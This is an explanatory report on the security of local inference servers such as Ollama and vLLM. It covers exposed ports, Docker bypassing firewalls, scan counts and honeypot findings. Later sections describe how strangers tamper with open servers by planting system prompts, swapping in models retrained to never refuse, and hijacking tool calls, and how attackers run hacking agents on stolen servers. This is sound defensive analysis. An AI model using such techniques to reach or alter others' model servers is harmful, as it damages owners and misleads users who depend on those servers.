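# Open-weight models on local inference servers: the security boundary between the application and the model endpoint

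## What is a local inference server, and what does an application trust when it calls one?

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer has put the trained parameters online for anyone to download, whatever the licence. An inference server is a program that loads a model and answers requests for the model's output over a network interface. A local inference server is one that a person or organisation runs on their own hardware. Chat windows, coding assistants and document search tools can send their prompts to it instead of to a commercial service such as OpenAI's.

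Five such servers are in wide use. Ollama downloads and runs a model with a single command. LM Studio is a desktop application with a built-in server. llama-server is part of llama.cpp, a C and C++ project that runs models on CPUs as well as graphics cards. vLLM and SGLang mostly serve many users at once from data-centre hardware. All five accept the request format OpenAI introduced for its own service, so a developer can often move an application from a hosted model to a local one by changing the address it calls.

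An application can load a model into its own memory or send requests to a server that runs it. One advantage of a server, according to Arm's *Start the LLM server with llama.cpp*, is that applications can query the model many times without starting and stopping it, even from another machine. But every program that can reach the server's address can send it requests, and the application has to rely on whatever program answers at that address.

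### The model and its files

The parameters, or weights, are usually billions of numbers, distributed to users as ordinary files. llama.cpp and Ollama read the GGUF format, which stores the weights and descriptive metadata together. SGLang tries the safetensors format first and falls back to an older PyTorch format.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. A model with four billion parameters takes about 8 GB at 16 bits per weight. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison ran a model of that size, a version of Google's Gemma 3, from a 3.2 GB download published by an account called unsloth, not by Google. Anyone can publish such a conversion, and its users trust the converter as well as the original developer. According to llama.cpp's *README.md*, a user who names only a repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, gets the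 variant labelled Q4_K_M, or the first file in the repository if that variant does not exist.

A chat template is the rule, stored with the model, that turns a list of messages into the text the model reads. It puts markers around each message to show whether the developer, the user or the model wrote it. Some models come without a template, and a vLLM server then returns an error for every chat request, according to *OpenAI Compatible Server*, the documentation for nm-vllm, an older vLLM variant.

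A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour, for instance by making it better at one company's paperwork. In vLLM, the operator attaches an adapter by pairing a name with a file path. An adapter can be private even when the base model is public, so model extraction (reconstructing a model from its answers) can still be a concern.

### One chat request, step by step

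For example, when a user asks an assistant about a company's documents, the application builds a list of messages: the developer's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, the new question and perhaps some passages from the documents. It may add descriptions of tools, which are functions the application can run when the model outputs a call to them. In the common chat format, the application sends the whole list again at every turn, so a single intercepted request can reveal an entire conversation.

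The application sends the list over HTTP to an endpoint. The endpoint's address consists of a base URL, which the user or an administrator configures, and a route, which the application adds. In a sample request for SGLang, the base URL points to port 30000 on localhost, meaning the same machine, and the route is `/v1/chat/completions`. A header can carry an optional API key, a secret string that the caller and the server both hold, and the body contains a model name and the messages. In LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to documents, the default settings for SGLang are plain HTTP to localhost, no key and a model called "default".

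The application assumes that the right program is listening, but plain HTTP doesn't prove it. HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, makes the server present a certificate. However, vLLM uses plain HTTP unless the operator supplies a private key file and a certificate file, and SGLang and llama-server have neither file configured by default. The port number is weak evidence of which program is listening. LM Studio uses port 1234 by default, according to AI SDK's *LM Studio Provider*, and so does an unrelated server, according to mistral.rs' *Configure the HTTP server*. If the wrong program is listening on the port, it receives the prompt and the API key.

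If the application and the server run on the same machine, requests never travel over a cable, and plain HTTP does little harm. Anyone who can capture traffic between two machines, however, can read prompts and answers sent over plain HTTP. In large deployments, several machines behind the endpoint share the work of running one model. According to vLLM's *Security*, communication between those machines is insecure by default, and operators must put them on an isolated network. Encryption does not hide requests or answers from the server's operator, who can turn on logging. SGLang's request logging is off by default, but at its highest level of detail it records every input and output.

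If the operator has set a key, vLLM accepts a request only when the token in its Authorization header matches that key. A match proves that the caller has the key but does not identify the person or program calling. If the operator has set no key, the server answers anyone who can connect.

Next the server applies the chat template and passes the resulting text to the model, without returning it to the application. llama-server takes the template from the model's metadata unless the operator supplies another, so by default the person who made the model file also decides how the developer's instructions are formatted.

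The application also has no sure way to learn which model wrote the answer. The model name in a request is only a label, and the operator can set any alias they like. One sample request for llama.cpp asks a local llama-server for "gpt-4", a proprietary OpenAI model. If the user names no model, vLLM's command-line client uses the first one the server lists, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. Replies from llama-server include a `system_fingerprint` field, but according to mvysny's *A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints*, it holds the build tag of the server software, so it does not identify the weights. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* advises users on untrusted networks to compare a downloaded model's hash, a short value computed from the file's contents, with a known good value. SGLang can check files this way if the operator chooses. These checks help the operator,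 but the application still has to trust the operator about which model is running.

The reply comes back as structured data, with the answer in one field and, for some models, the reasoning in another. It may include a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. The model produces only text, and a parser in the server converts text of the right shape into a call. In vLLM, the operator can choose the parser. The application then runs the function with the application's own access to files, databases or email. A false call to Willison's example tool, which tells the time, would do no damage, but a coding agent may have a tool that runs shell commands. Whoever controls the replies to that agent can propose commands for the user's machine, and only the application's own checks can block them.

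Some servers also run tools themselves. The owner of an LM Studio server can let callers use tools the owner has connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside software. LM Studio's *Server Settings* lists this as a possible security risk if the tools can reach the file system or private data. This is the only setting described so far that requires callers to authenticate.

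### What "local" leaves open

"Local" refers to where the model runs, and a local server may still accept connections from other machines. LM Studio's documentation uses the word this way when it describes serving local models "either on localhost or on the network".

On the machine itself, two settings determine how clients can reach the server, the port and the bind address. The port is a number the operating system uses to direct an incoming connection to the right program. The bind address selects the network interface on which that program accepts connections. The address 127.0.0.1, or localhost, belongs to the loopback interface, which only programs on the same machine can reach directly. If the bind address is 0.0.0.0, the server listens on all of the machine's IPv4 interfaces. Colleagues on the office network can then connect, and so can anyone on the internet if no firewall or router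 blocks them. A server is exposed if it answers requests from the public internet, whether or not its owner intended it to.

LM Studio's server reuses its last port unless the user picks one, according to LM Studio's *lms server start*. The sample request in LM Studio's *Authentication* uses port 1234.

| Server | Default port | Default bind address | Default authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 11434 | 127.0.0.1 | None |
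| vLLM | 8000 | All interfaces (0.0.0.0) | None; API key optional |
| llama.cpp's llama-server | 8080 | 127.0.0.1 | None; API key optional |
| LM Studio | Last port used, commonly 1234 | 127.0.0.1 | None; API tokens optional |
| SGLang | 30000 | 127.0.0.1 | None; API key optional |

vLLM listens on every network interface by default, which is easy to miss because its option list gives the default host as "None". The server's code turns that value into an empty address, which the operating system treats as every interface. The mistral.rs server and Google's LiteRT-LM also listen on every interface by default, using the address 0.0.0.0.

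The other four servers in the table rely on loopback instead of authentication. That is defensible on a laptop with one user, but an operator who changes the bind address also removes the only barrier. *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from the hosting company centron, makes this point about Ollama, where one environment variable changes the address. LM Studio's developers recommend authentication for any bind address other than 127.0.0.1. Loopback also lets in every program on the machine, including web browsers, regardless of which account runs it. Operators who want tighter control can have vLLM or llama-server listen on a Unix domain socket, a special file through which programs on one machine communicate. File permissions then determine which accounts can connect, and the server opens no port for requests.

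A local inference server may not run the model on the local machine. An older version of Ollama's FAQ stated that conversation data does not leave the machine. Ollama has since added cloud models, which run on the company's computers, and the current FAQ excludes them from that promise. The company processes prompts and responses for cloud models but says it does not store them or train on them. A local Ollama instance forwards these requests to the company, so an application that connects only to localhost can still send its prompts off the machine. Ollama has a setting that turns off the cloud features.

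When other machines need access to the server, operators usually add an API key or a reverse proxy. An API key protects only the routes where the server checks it, and vLLM leaves some routes unchecked. A reverse proxy is a program in front of the server that checks requests and forwards only those it allows. llama-gguf-inference, a packaged version of llama-server, includes a small proxy that listens on port 8000, checks the caller's key, and forwards requests to llama-server on the loopback interface, where other machines cannot reach it directly. A proxy can also add HTTPS and limit how many requests each caller sends.

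But a proxy restricts access only if it is configured to do so. The sample configuration for the Nginx web server in Ollama's FAQ forwards every request without requiring a login. An operator who copies it unchanged adds a proxy but no access control. The llama.cpp maintainers are stricter than most. In their security policy, they tell people who must work on an untrusted network not to use llama-server at all.

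### Four boundaries

Security engineers commonly sort harm under three headings. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can read something. Integrity means that only the intended people can change it, and availability means that it works when its users need it. Applied to the request path, these headings give different answers at four boundaries:

| Boundary | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
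|---|---|---|---|
| Network to server: who can connect and which routes they can use | Model lists, settings, private adapters | The model and its configuration | Computing time; the running service |
| Application to chosen endpoint: what answers at the configured address | Prompts, documents, the API key | Answers and tool calls | The application, if the endpoint stalls or refuses |
| Request content to server process: what the server does with the data it receives | Files and internal services within the server's reach | The server program and its machine | Memory, disk and the server process |
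| One user to another: what separates people who share a server | Other users' prompts and media | The input on which an answer rests | A fair share of the machine |

The network boundary matters most for management routes, which change the server or its models, for example by creating or deleting a model. A stranger who reaches one of these routes can change what every other user gets, while one who can only send prompts uses up electricity and computing time. vLLM's routes for updating the model's weights and pausing generation don't require the API key.

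At the boundary between the application and its endpoint, the application needs protection from the server, because the server, or a program in its place, may be hostile. Requiring a key on the genuine server does not protect an application that somebody has pointed at a different one. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not help either, because the application itself opens this connection.

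A request can be harmful even when the caller is legitimate. A user with a valid key may pass along an image address from a web page, and the server will fetch it. vLLM's developers warn that the address can point to an internal service that outsiders cannot reach, an attack known as server-side request forgery (SSRF). A request can also exhaust the server's memory. vLLM's documentation describes a payload of a few hundred bytes that can expand to hundreds of gigabytes, and vLLM now sets a limit before it allocates the space. Projects differ in how they handle such failures. The llama.cpp maintainers treat denial-of-service bugs in the server as ordinary issues, outside their private process for reporting vulnerabilities, so an operator who needs the server to stay available has to plan for crashes and overload.

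The boundary between users exists only on a shared server, and it can fail even when every user is authorized. vLLM keeps a prefix cache, which stores intermediate results so that the server can skip work on the start of a prompt it has already processed. Another user can measure the time saved and learn whether somebody has sent a prompt with the same opening. On Ollama, one busy script can also keep everyone else waiting, because by default the server processes one request at a time for each model and queues up to 512 more before it rejects new ones.

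## How does a server meant for one machine become reachable by others?

Ollama confirms that its local API requires no authentication, so by default the loopback address is the only barrier around the server. Anything that lets outside connections reach the server gives strangers the same access as the owner. An owner can cause this by changing the bind address, publishing a container's port, or setting up a tunnel or proxy. In the first two cases, how widely the server is exposed depends on whether the machine has a public address.

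### Bind addresses and public addresses

The `OLLAMA_HOST` environment variable changes Ollama's bind address. The macOS and Linux examples in Ollama's *FAQ* set it to `0.0.0.0:11434`. With that setting, an owner who only wants to reach the server from a second laptop opens it to every machine that can send traffic to it.

People usually open Ollama to other machines for convenience, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, a post by LeakIX, a service that scans the internet for unprotected systems. They need access from another machine, so they set the listening address to 0.0.0.0, and Ollama displays no warning. LeakIX compares this with Redis, a database that had the same problem until 2016, when its developers made it refuse outside connections unless the operator explicitly allows them. Ollama's maintainers have rejected several code contributions that would add built-in authentication,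 and they recommend using a proxy instead. LeakIX calls that negligence. Its scan shows that thousands of owners have no working proxy, but not what share of all owners they are, because nobody can count the servers that stay private.

Other software can also make the change for the owner. Digital Matters' *Local AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that Nvidia's NemoClaw set Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0.

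ngrok, a company that provides tunnels to local servers, tells users that 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama listen on the local network and not on the internet. In most homes that is right. The router holds the only public IPv4 address and drops incoming connections unless somebody has told it to forward a port. A rented cloud machine often has a public address of its own, and there the same setting opens the server to the whole internet unless the hosting company's firewall blocks the port. On such a machine, vLLM's default bind address has the same effect.

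A large share of the exposed servers run on cloud machines. In LeakIX's scan, four hosting companies (Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo) hosted 4,097 of 12,269 servers, or one third. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), a study by a company that maps the internet, notes that many hosting companies publish tutorials on running a language model on their machines.

*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, placed 56% of exposed Ollama hosts in fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers. A broader grouping of the same hosts put 32% in home and telecom networks, the same share as in the largest cloud companies' networks. LeakIX's smaller study therefore goes too far in concluding that exposed servers "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks".

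The study does not explain how the home servers became reachable through their routers. Port forwarding and IPv6 are two possibilities. IPv6 has enough addresses to give each device a public one, so only a firewall rule keeps strangers out. In *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) found 281.9 million devices at the edges of IPv6 networks in 73 countries and regions, and 2.5% of them exposed at least one of the services on the list they checked for. That list included Ollama, vLLM and LM Studio, but most of the services on it have nothing to do with AI.

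### Publishing a container port with Docker

Docker runs programs in containers, which package a program with its files and give it a private network. Ollama's *Docker* page lists four commands for starting the server, one for each type of hardware. All four include the option `-p 11434:11434`, and the page has no note about who can connect afterwards.

The option publishes a port. The first number is the port on the host, the machine that runs the container, and the second is the port inside the container. The user can put an address in front of these numbers to choose one of the host's interfaces. Without an address, Docker publishes the port on all the host's addresses, both IPv4 and IPv6. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* describes this behaviour as "insecure by default".

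Ollama's own default does not protect a server running in a container. A container has its own loopback interface, separate from the host's, and a server that listened only on that interface could not receive traffic from a published port. The server therefore has to accept connections from outside the container, and Docker controls where those connections can come from.

Many owners would expect a firewall to protect them from this mistake. Suppose somebody rents a Linux machine with a public address and uses ufw, the simple firewall tool that ships with Debian and Ubuntu, to block all incoming connections except their own remote login. They then run Ollama's Docker command.

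1. Docker adds an address translation rule to the host. It redirects traffic for port 11434, on any of the host's addresses, to the container.
2. A stranger's request arrives at the public address. The host applies Docker's rule and replaces the destination with the container's private address.
3. The host now treats the request as traffic to pass along, because it is no longer addressed to the host itself. ufw's rules for incoming connections apply only to traffic addressed to the host, so ufw never checks the request.
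4. The request reaches Ollama, which answers it.

Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* confirms this order of events and describes the result as "effectively ignoring your firewall configuration". The owner may not notice, because ufw still lists incoming connections as blocked.

With `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`, Docker's rule matches only requests to the host's loopback address, so a request to the public address never reaches the container.

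| Who tries to connect | `-p 11434:11434` | `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` |
|---|---|---|
| A program on the host | Connects | Connects |
| Another container on the same Docker network | Connects | Connects |
| Another machine on the local network | Connects, even if ufw blocks the port | Cannot connect; before Docker 28.0.0, a machine on the same network segment could |
| A stranger on the internet, if the host has a public address | Connects, even if ufw blocks the port | Cannot connect |

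The second row matters when the application also runs in a container. Containers on the same Docker network can reach one another's ports without `-p`, so the application can often use its Ollama server with no published port.

An administrator can also make 127.0.0.1 the default address for containers started without one. Docker has one setting for its standard network and another for networks that users create, and neither affects Swarm, Docker's system for running services across several machines. Operators can publish a port but limit who uses it by adding rules to DOCKER-USER, a firewall chain that Docker reserves for that purpose. A firewall outside the machine, such as a cloud provider's, still works because it drops the traffic before Docker's rules can redirect it.

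### Tunnels and proxies without a login

A tunnel can expose a server that still listens only on 127.0.0.1, so checking the bind address alone won't reveal the exposure. A small program on the owner's machine opens an outgoing connection to a tunnel company. The company assigns a public web address and sends requests for that address back through the connection. Home routers and most firewalls allow outgoing connections, so they don't block the tunnel.

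Ollama's FAQ gives one-line commands for two tunneling services, ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel. Neither these commands nor the FAQ's sample Nginx configuration requires callers to log in. All three also change the Host header, the part of a request that names the site the caller wanted, to `localhost:11434`. According to ngrok, Ollama would otherwise reject the remote requests because they are addressed to a different host name.

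ngrok's own guide to Ollama adds the missing login. The owner generates a long random token and saves a short policy file that rejects any request without it. ngrok applies the policy on its own servers, so rejected requests never reach the owner's machine.

A server can be exposed in several ways, so owners can't rule out exposure by checking one setting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, recommends requesting the server's model list from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. If a list comes back, even an empty one, the server is exposed. A timeout doesn't prove the server is safe, because it may still answer on IPv6, on another port, or through a domain name, proxy or tunnel.

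### How many servers are exposed?

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 175,000, and the security company Cyera estimates 300,000. The numbers differ partly because "exposed" is defined differently. A response that identifies the server as Ollama shows only that the server is visible. If the server also returns its list of models, strangers can read data from it without a login. To prove that strangers can use a model, a scanner has to get an answer to a prompt.

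Cisco and Censys both sent prompts to the servers they found. Cisco started from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and gave each server a simple test with a known answer. Censys used its own scanner and asked each model about its purpose and its prompt. The other counts did not involve sending prompts. They include insecurestack's attempt to repeat Cisco's search, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, and the security company Rapid7's scan, which Cornelißen describes.

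| Count | Period | How the researchers found servers | Servers | Visible, or answered a prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan: port 11434 and the word "Ollama" in the response | 1,139 | 214 answered |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Censys' Ollama scanner, on all ports | 21,100; 10,600 without likely decoys | About 1,500 answered |
| SentinelLABS, with Censys | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | Repeated scans, with each host counted once | 175,108 | Visible; many described their models' capabilities |
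| LeakIX | February 2026 | LeakIX's Ollama scanner; no authentication | 12,269 | Visible, with readable model lists |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan: the product label "Ollama", on any port | Over 25,000 | Visible; author read model lists from a sample of 254 |
| Rapid7, via Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Scan for open servers | 7,675 | Visible, with readable model lists; no prompts sent |

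The SentinelLABS figure is much larger than the others mainly because it counts every host that appeared at any point over 293 days. About 63,000 of those hosts (36%) appeared exactly once. Some were probably machines that their owners soon switched off or secured. Home internet providers also change customers' addresses from time to time, so one computer may appear as several hosts. About 23,000 hosts kept reappearing and produced roughly three quarters of the observations. That number is close to the 21,100 hosts that Censys found on a single day, so the two studies disagree much less than they appear to.

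Decoys are another reason that counts of exposed servers disagree. Security researchers run honeypots, which are fake servers set up to attract attackers and observe them. Censys found that more than half of its 21,100 hosts were in one Amazon network, where over 70% of the hosts offered 49 or more services. Real servers rarely run that many, and no host at Hetzner, the next largest network, offered more than 26. Censys therefore removed every host with more than 45 services, which halved its count. SentinelLABS does not describe a similar filter, and its persistent core may include many honeypots because they tend to run all the time. Rapid7 also warned that counts should exclude probable decoys, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*.

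Cisco's count is low for a different reason. It includes only servers that Shodan had already indexed on the default port, and Censys found over a quarter of its servers on other ports. Cisco may also have counted some machines it shouldn't have. Many of its hosts identified their software as Uvicorn, a Python web server. Ollama does not use Uvicorn, so those hosts may have been running proxies, imitations or unrelated programs.

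Cisco got a model to answer on 19% of the servers it found, and Censys on 14%. These shares are probably the best guide to how many visible servers a stranger could use immediately, though both are more than a year old. Servers that did not answer were not necessarily protected. Cisco attributes most of these cases to servers with no model loaded, and Censys could not rule out timeouts.

### Is the number growing?

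insecurestack treats the rise from 1,139 to more than 25,000 as a 22-fold increase in seven months. The author concedes that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama but thinks this cannot explain the whole difference. The Censys study suggests that method could explain most of it. In the same month as Cisco's search, Censys found nine times as many servers after removing decoys and almost nineteen times as many before. insecurestack also describes its search as the same as Cisco's, but the two queries differ. Cisco's example specifies port 11434, while insecurestack's relies on Shodan's product label and names no port.

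LeakIX's count in February 2026 can't be validly compared with Rapid7's in November either, because the companies used different scanners and may have treated decoys differently. The comparison would suggest the opposite trend, a fall of 37%. The figures for Germany show how much the method matters. LeakIX found 1,364 exposed servers there in February, insecurestack found 3,550 in April, and Rapid7 found 1,306 in November. The actual number is unlikely to have nearly tripled in two months and then fallen back to about where it started.

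A valid comparison needs the same scanner, the same detection rule and periods of the same length. Censys comes closest, but it counts servers exposing any AI-related software, which is a much broader category. Its count rose 63%, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*). Exposure of industrial control systems rose by only 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*), so a general improvement in Censys' scanner is unlikely to explain the increase. But 113,926 of the servers in the July count run n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, which isn't an inference server. The Censys figures therefore show that people are exposing more AI software, but not whether the number of exposed Ollama servers is rising or falling.

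Other large figures also measure something different. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by the company Mysterium VPN of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, 2% of which required an HTTP login. Intruder, another security company, chose its targets by searching public records of website certificates for names that begin with "ai" or "llm". This method misses servers that have only a numerical address, so it can show what kinds of mistakes people make but not how many servers exist. Cyera's 300,000 is an estimate, and it can't be compared with the scans without knowing what period it covers and what counted as a server.

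Rapid7's count of 7,675 and insecurestack's 25,000 give a reasonable range for the number of Ollama servers visible on a single day. The range may miss servers on IPv6, which has too many addresses to scan in full. None of these counts shows how the servers became exposed, since an open port looks much the same whether the owner set `OLLAMA_HOST` or published a port with Docker.

### What does it mean that a server advertises tool-calling?

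SentinelLABS reports that more than 48% of the hosts it observed advertise tool-calling. It describes these hosts as "configured with tool-calling capabilities" that let them execute code and interact with outside systems, and rates this the most severe risk in its study. If that description were right, a stranger could operate software on tens of thousands of machines by sending prompts.

When a scanner queries an Ollama server about a model, the server returns a list of the model's capabilities, such as "completion" for writing text and "tools" for tool-calling. The "tools" label means that the model can accept descriptions of functions and write a call to one of them in the expected format. The label appears even if the owner has just downloaded the model and never connected it to anything, so it isn't evidence that the model is connected to any tools.

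The application normally holds the tools and runs the model's tool calls. A stranger who contacts an exposed Ollama server directly therefore has to supply their own tool descriptions, and the server returns any tool calls to the stranger, who would run them on their own computer. The stranger can use the model for free but can't access the owner's files or email.

The 48% figure is therefore better evidence of which models people download than of what they have connected to them. The same caution applies to hosts that offer both a chat model and an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can search it. SentinelLABS takes this pairing as a sign of systems that search private documents. That may well be right, but the documents and the search software would be in a separate application, which a scan of the Ollama port does not examine.

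The danger is real where an exposed program runs tools itself, as an LM Studio server can if its owner allows it, or where the application is exposed along with the model. Researchers would have to look for such programs directly to find out how common they are.

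## What can a stranger do with an open endpoint without exploiting a flaw?

If an exposed Ollama server has no proxy in front of it, a stranger can send chat requests and delete models through the same port, using only Ollama's public documentation. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports that Tenable, a company whose scanner checks networks for weaknesses, gives unauthenticated access to Ollama a severity score of 10.0, the maximum on the standard scale. The score doesn't measure how often strangers misuse that access.

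### What each function gives a stranger

In the table below, a registry is a server that stores models for others to download. Ollama uses its own company's registry unless the model's name includes another registry's address.

| Function | What a stranger can do with it | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Generate text | Run prompts on the owner's hardware | Theft of computing time |
| List models | Read the name and exact size of every model | Disclosure |
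| Show a model's details | Read its stored system prompt, chat template and settings | Disclosure |
| Create or copy a model | Add a model, or replace one under its existing name | Tampering |
| Pull a model | Make the server download from an address the stranger picks | Tampering; a full disk |
| Push a model | Make the server upload a model to a registry | Disclosure |
| Delete a model | Remove it from the disk | Destruction |

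Generating text does the least lasting damage. The owner's requests may have to wait in the queue, but nothing on the server changes. The stranger also can't use text generation to read the owner's earlier conversations, because the server keeps no memory between calls.

Exposing a list of models is probably harmless for most owners, because their models are public. But LeakIX found proprietary fine-tuned models on some exposed servers, and their names can reveal a customer or an unannounced project.

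A stranger may be able to read the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, depending on where the developer put it. Ollama lets an owner save a system prompt as part of a model, and anyone who requests that model's details then gets the full text. Many applications instead send their instructions with each request, so the server has no stored copy to return.

Tampering is more serious because it affects other users. A caller can take an existing model, attach a new system prompt and save the result under any name, including one already in use. If the owner's application requests that name, it will get the altered model from then on, without an error. An application that sends its own system prompt overrides the planted one, but a changed chat template would still take effect. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw*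 (2026) describes lasting instructions planted through an open Ollama API in broadly this way.

A stranger can use the pull function to fill the disk, or to install a model the owner would never have chosen, such as one that somebody has retrained not to refuse requests. If the stranger puts their own address in the model's name, the incoming connection proves that the server accepts commands and can reach the internet, even if the pull fails. The stranger could also use the push function to copy private weights off the server.

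If a stranger deletes a public model, the owner can download it again, which takes some hours and bandwidth, but a deleted fine-tuned model with no backup is lost.

### Who pays for the computing time?

Security companies call the theft of model access "LLMjacking". According to *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), Clark's employer, the cloud security company Sysdig, coined the word in May 2024 to describe thieves using stolen cloud credentials, not open endpoints, to run commercial models on a victim's account. Sysdig calculated that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that victims have since received fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

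Those figures don't apply to an open local server, although reports often use the same word for both cases. Commercial services charge for each token, the small unit of text in which models read and write. A local server has no such charge, so a stranger's use mainly slows it down for the owner. The owner also pays for electricity, but a graphics card that draws 400 watts around the clock uses 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs a few dollars at most household rates. On a rented machine with a fixed hourly price, a stranger may add nothing to the bill.

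The cost can be much higher if the open server passes requests on to a paid service. LiteLLM, a gateway program, is built to give applications a single address and forward their requests to commercial models on the owner's accounts. According to Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, LiteLLM accepts any key if the operator hasn't set a master key.

Ollama's cloud models create a similar risk on servers that their owners think of as local. A model with ":cloud" in its name appears in the server's list beside the others but runs on the Ollama company's computers. If the owner has signed the server in to an Ollama account, a stranger who sends a prompt to that model uses the owner's account. The stranger would use up the allowance on a fixed plan, or add to the bill on a plan that charges by use.

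Rapid7's scan in November 2026 found at least one cloud model on 79% of exposed Ollama servers, as Cornelißen reports. The share at risk is at most 79% and perhaps much lower, because a listed cloud model doesn't prove that anyone has signed in, and Rapid7 sent no prompts to find out. According to Ransomfeed, Rapid7 also found no case of a stranger using an owner's subscription. Owners who run only local models can remove the risk by setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` and restarting the server.

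### Traces on real servers

A model that a stranger pulls or creates shows up in the server's model list, so the list is a partial record of the commands the server has accepted. Rapid7 read the lists of all 7,675 servers in its scan and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them, or 54.8%. Cornelißen gives the main kinds:

| Trace in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names such as "zzvitals-beacon" or "verif_sys", some containing the server's own IP address | 3,091 |
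| Models pulled from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 |
| Models pulled from free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 |
| Models named "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" or "claude-3-opus", probably small models under a new name | 1,190 |
| Encoded file paths, for instance to the system's password file | 55 |

The rows add up to 7,874, so many of the servers carried more than one kind of trace.

The first three rows fit a known technique. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the security company GreyNoise ran a decoy AI system and recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions. In one of the two campaigns it identified, somebody sent servers registry addresses that made the servers connect back to the sender's machine, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems*. A marker with the server's address in its name would serve the same purpose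 of recording which machines work. Some markers dated from June 2026 and were still there in November, which suggests that the servers' owners never checked for them.

The renamed models are weaker evidence, because the list looks the same regardless of who renamed a model or why. Some programs require a particular model name, and an owner can give a local model the alias "gpt-4" to make them work. A stranger might do the same to make an open server work with their own software, or to pass off a small model as an expensive one.

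The 55 servers with file paths are the most worrying. Whoever left the paths wanted passwords, environment variables and Amazon cloud settings, and on ten servers also the private key that identifies the server to Ollama's cloud service. The method resembles an attack on a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34. The paths prove that someone tried to get the files, but Rapid7 can't tell whether they succeeded because it doesn't know which versions the servers ran.

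The 54.8% figure could be too low, because a careful intruder can delete the entry afterwards. It could also be too high, because a decoy that accepts model-creation requests may collect the same traces as a real server, and some of the markers may come from researchers testing whether servers would carry out their requests. The figure also doesn't show how many people were involved, since one person with a script can mark thousands of machines in a day. It is still the best evidence available that strangers change things on real servers rather than just find them.

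### What strangers ask of a decoy

Decoy servers record every request, so they provide detail that a scan of model lists can't. The largest recent set belongs to Vectoral, which sells fraud detection to AI companies. In late October 2026, it put 14 decoys online, each imitating Ollama, vLLM or LiteLLM with its protections left off. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses (Lenhard, 2026, *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*).

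In 76.5% of these requests, the sender asked for a model list or version number, or checked whether the server was running. Companies such as Censys and Rapid7 send similar requests when they count exposed servers, so some of the senders were probably doing research. Another 7.5% of requests were attempts to find passwords and configuration files, and 6.4% were attempted attacks on unrelated software such as WordPress, of a kind that any machine on the internet receives.

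Only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a generation request, and many of those requests were tests. One popular test was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with the numbers changed each time so that a canned reply would fail. Some visitors asked the model to name itself without repeating its alias. Visitors evidently expect decoys and mislabelled models. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times and demanded a reply beginning "ROUTER_OK", which looks like an automatic check by a service that spreads its customers' prompts over many servers.

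Requests to tamper with models or settings were even rarer. They made up 0.7% of the total and came from 342 addresses. Some visitors tried to save a "never refuse" character as a new model. About 40 requests were attempts to create a model from a system file, using file paths much like those Rapid7 found. Three senders used the download function to look for other machines on the decoy's internal network. Lenhard was most struck by attempts to replace the model being served, which could give the attacker control of an application's tool calls.

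This is consistent with Rapid7's result. Only 3% of visiting addresses try to change anything, but each server gets hundreds of visitors over a few months, and each entry stays until somebody deletes it. A few persistent scanners would therefore be enough to leave traces of change on more than half of real servers.

Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an individual investigator who set up a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to pose as a powerful private AI server. Shodan listed it within three hours. It received 113,000 requests in a month, 23% of them aimed at AI functions, according to AppSec Adventures' *LLMjacking* (2026). The visitors who used it wanted free computing. They had it process technical documentation and social media data and write erotic novels, and none tried to take over the machine.

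Someone using a stolen server may not know it is stolen. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy that imitated a model server, which somebody found and added to a collection of "free" model backends. The decoy then received a real programmer's session with a coding agent, including the session history, file contents and a list of the tools on the programmer's computer.

### Attack tools that run on other people's models

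In 2026 several security companies caught people using open servers to supply the models for hacking software. These tools are agents, which run on the attacker's machines, request each next step from a model, and then carry it out. The attacker can switch an agent from a paid service to a stranger's Ollama server by changing the base URL. The attacks come from the attacker's machines, so a victim who traces them would not normally find the server's owner.

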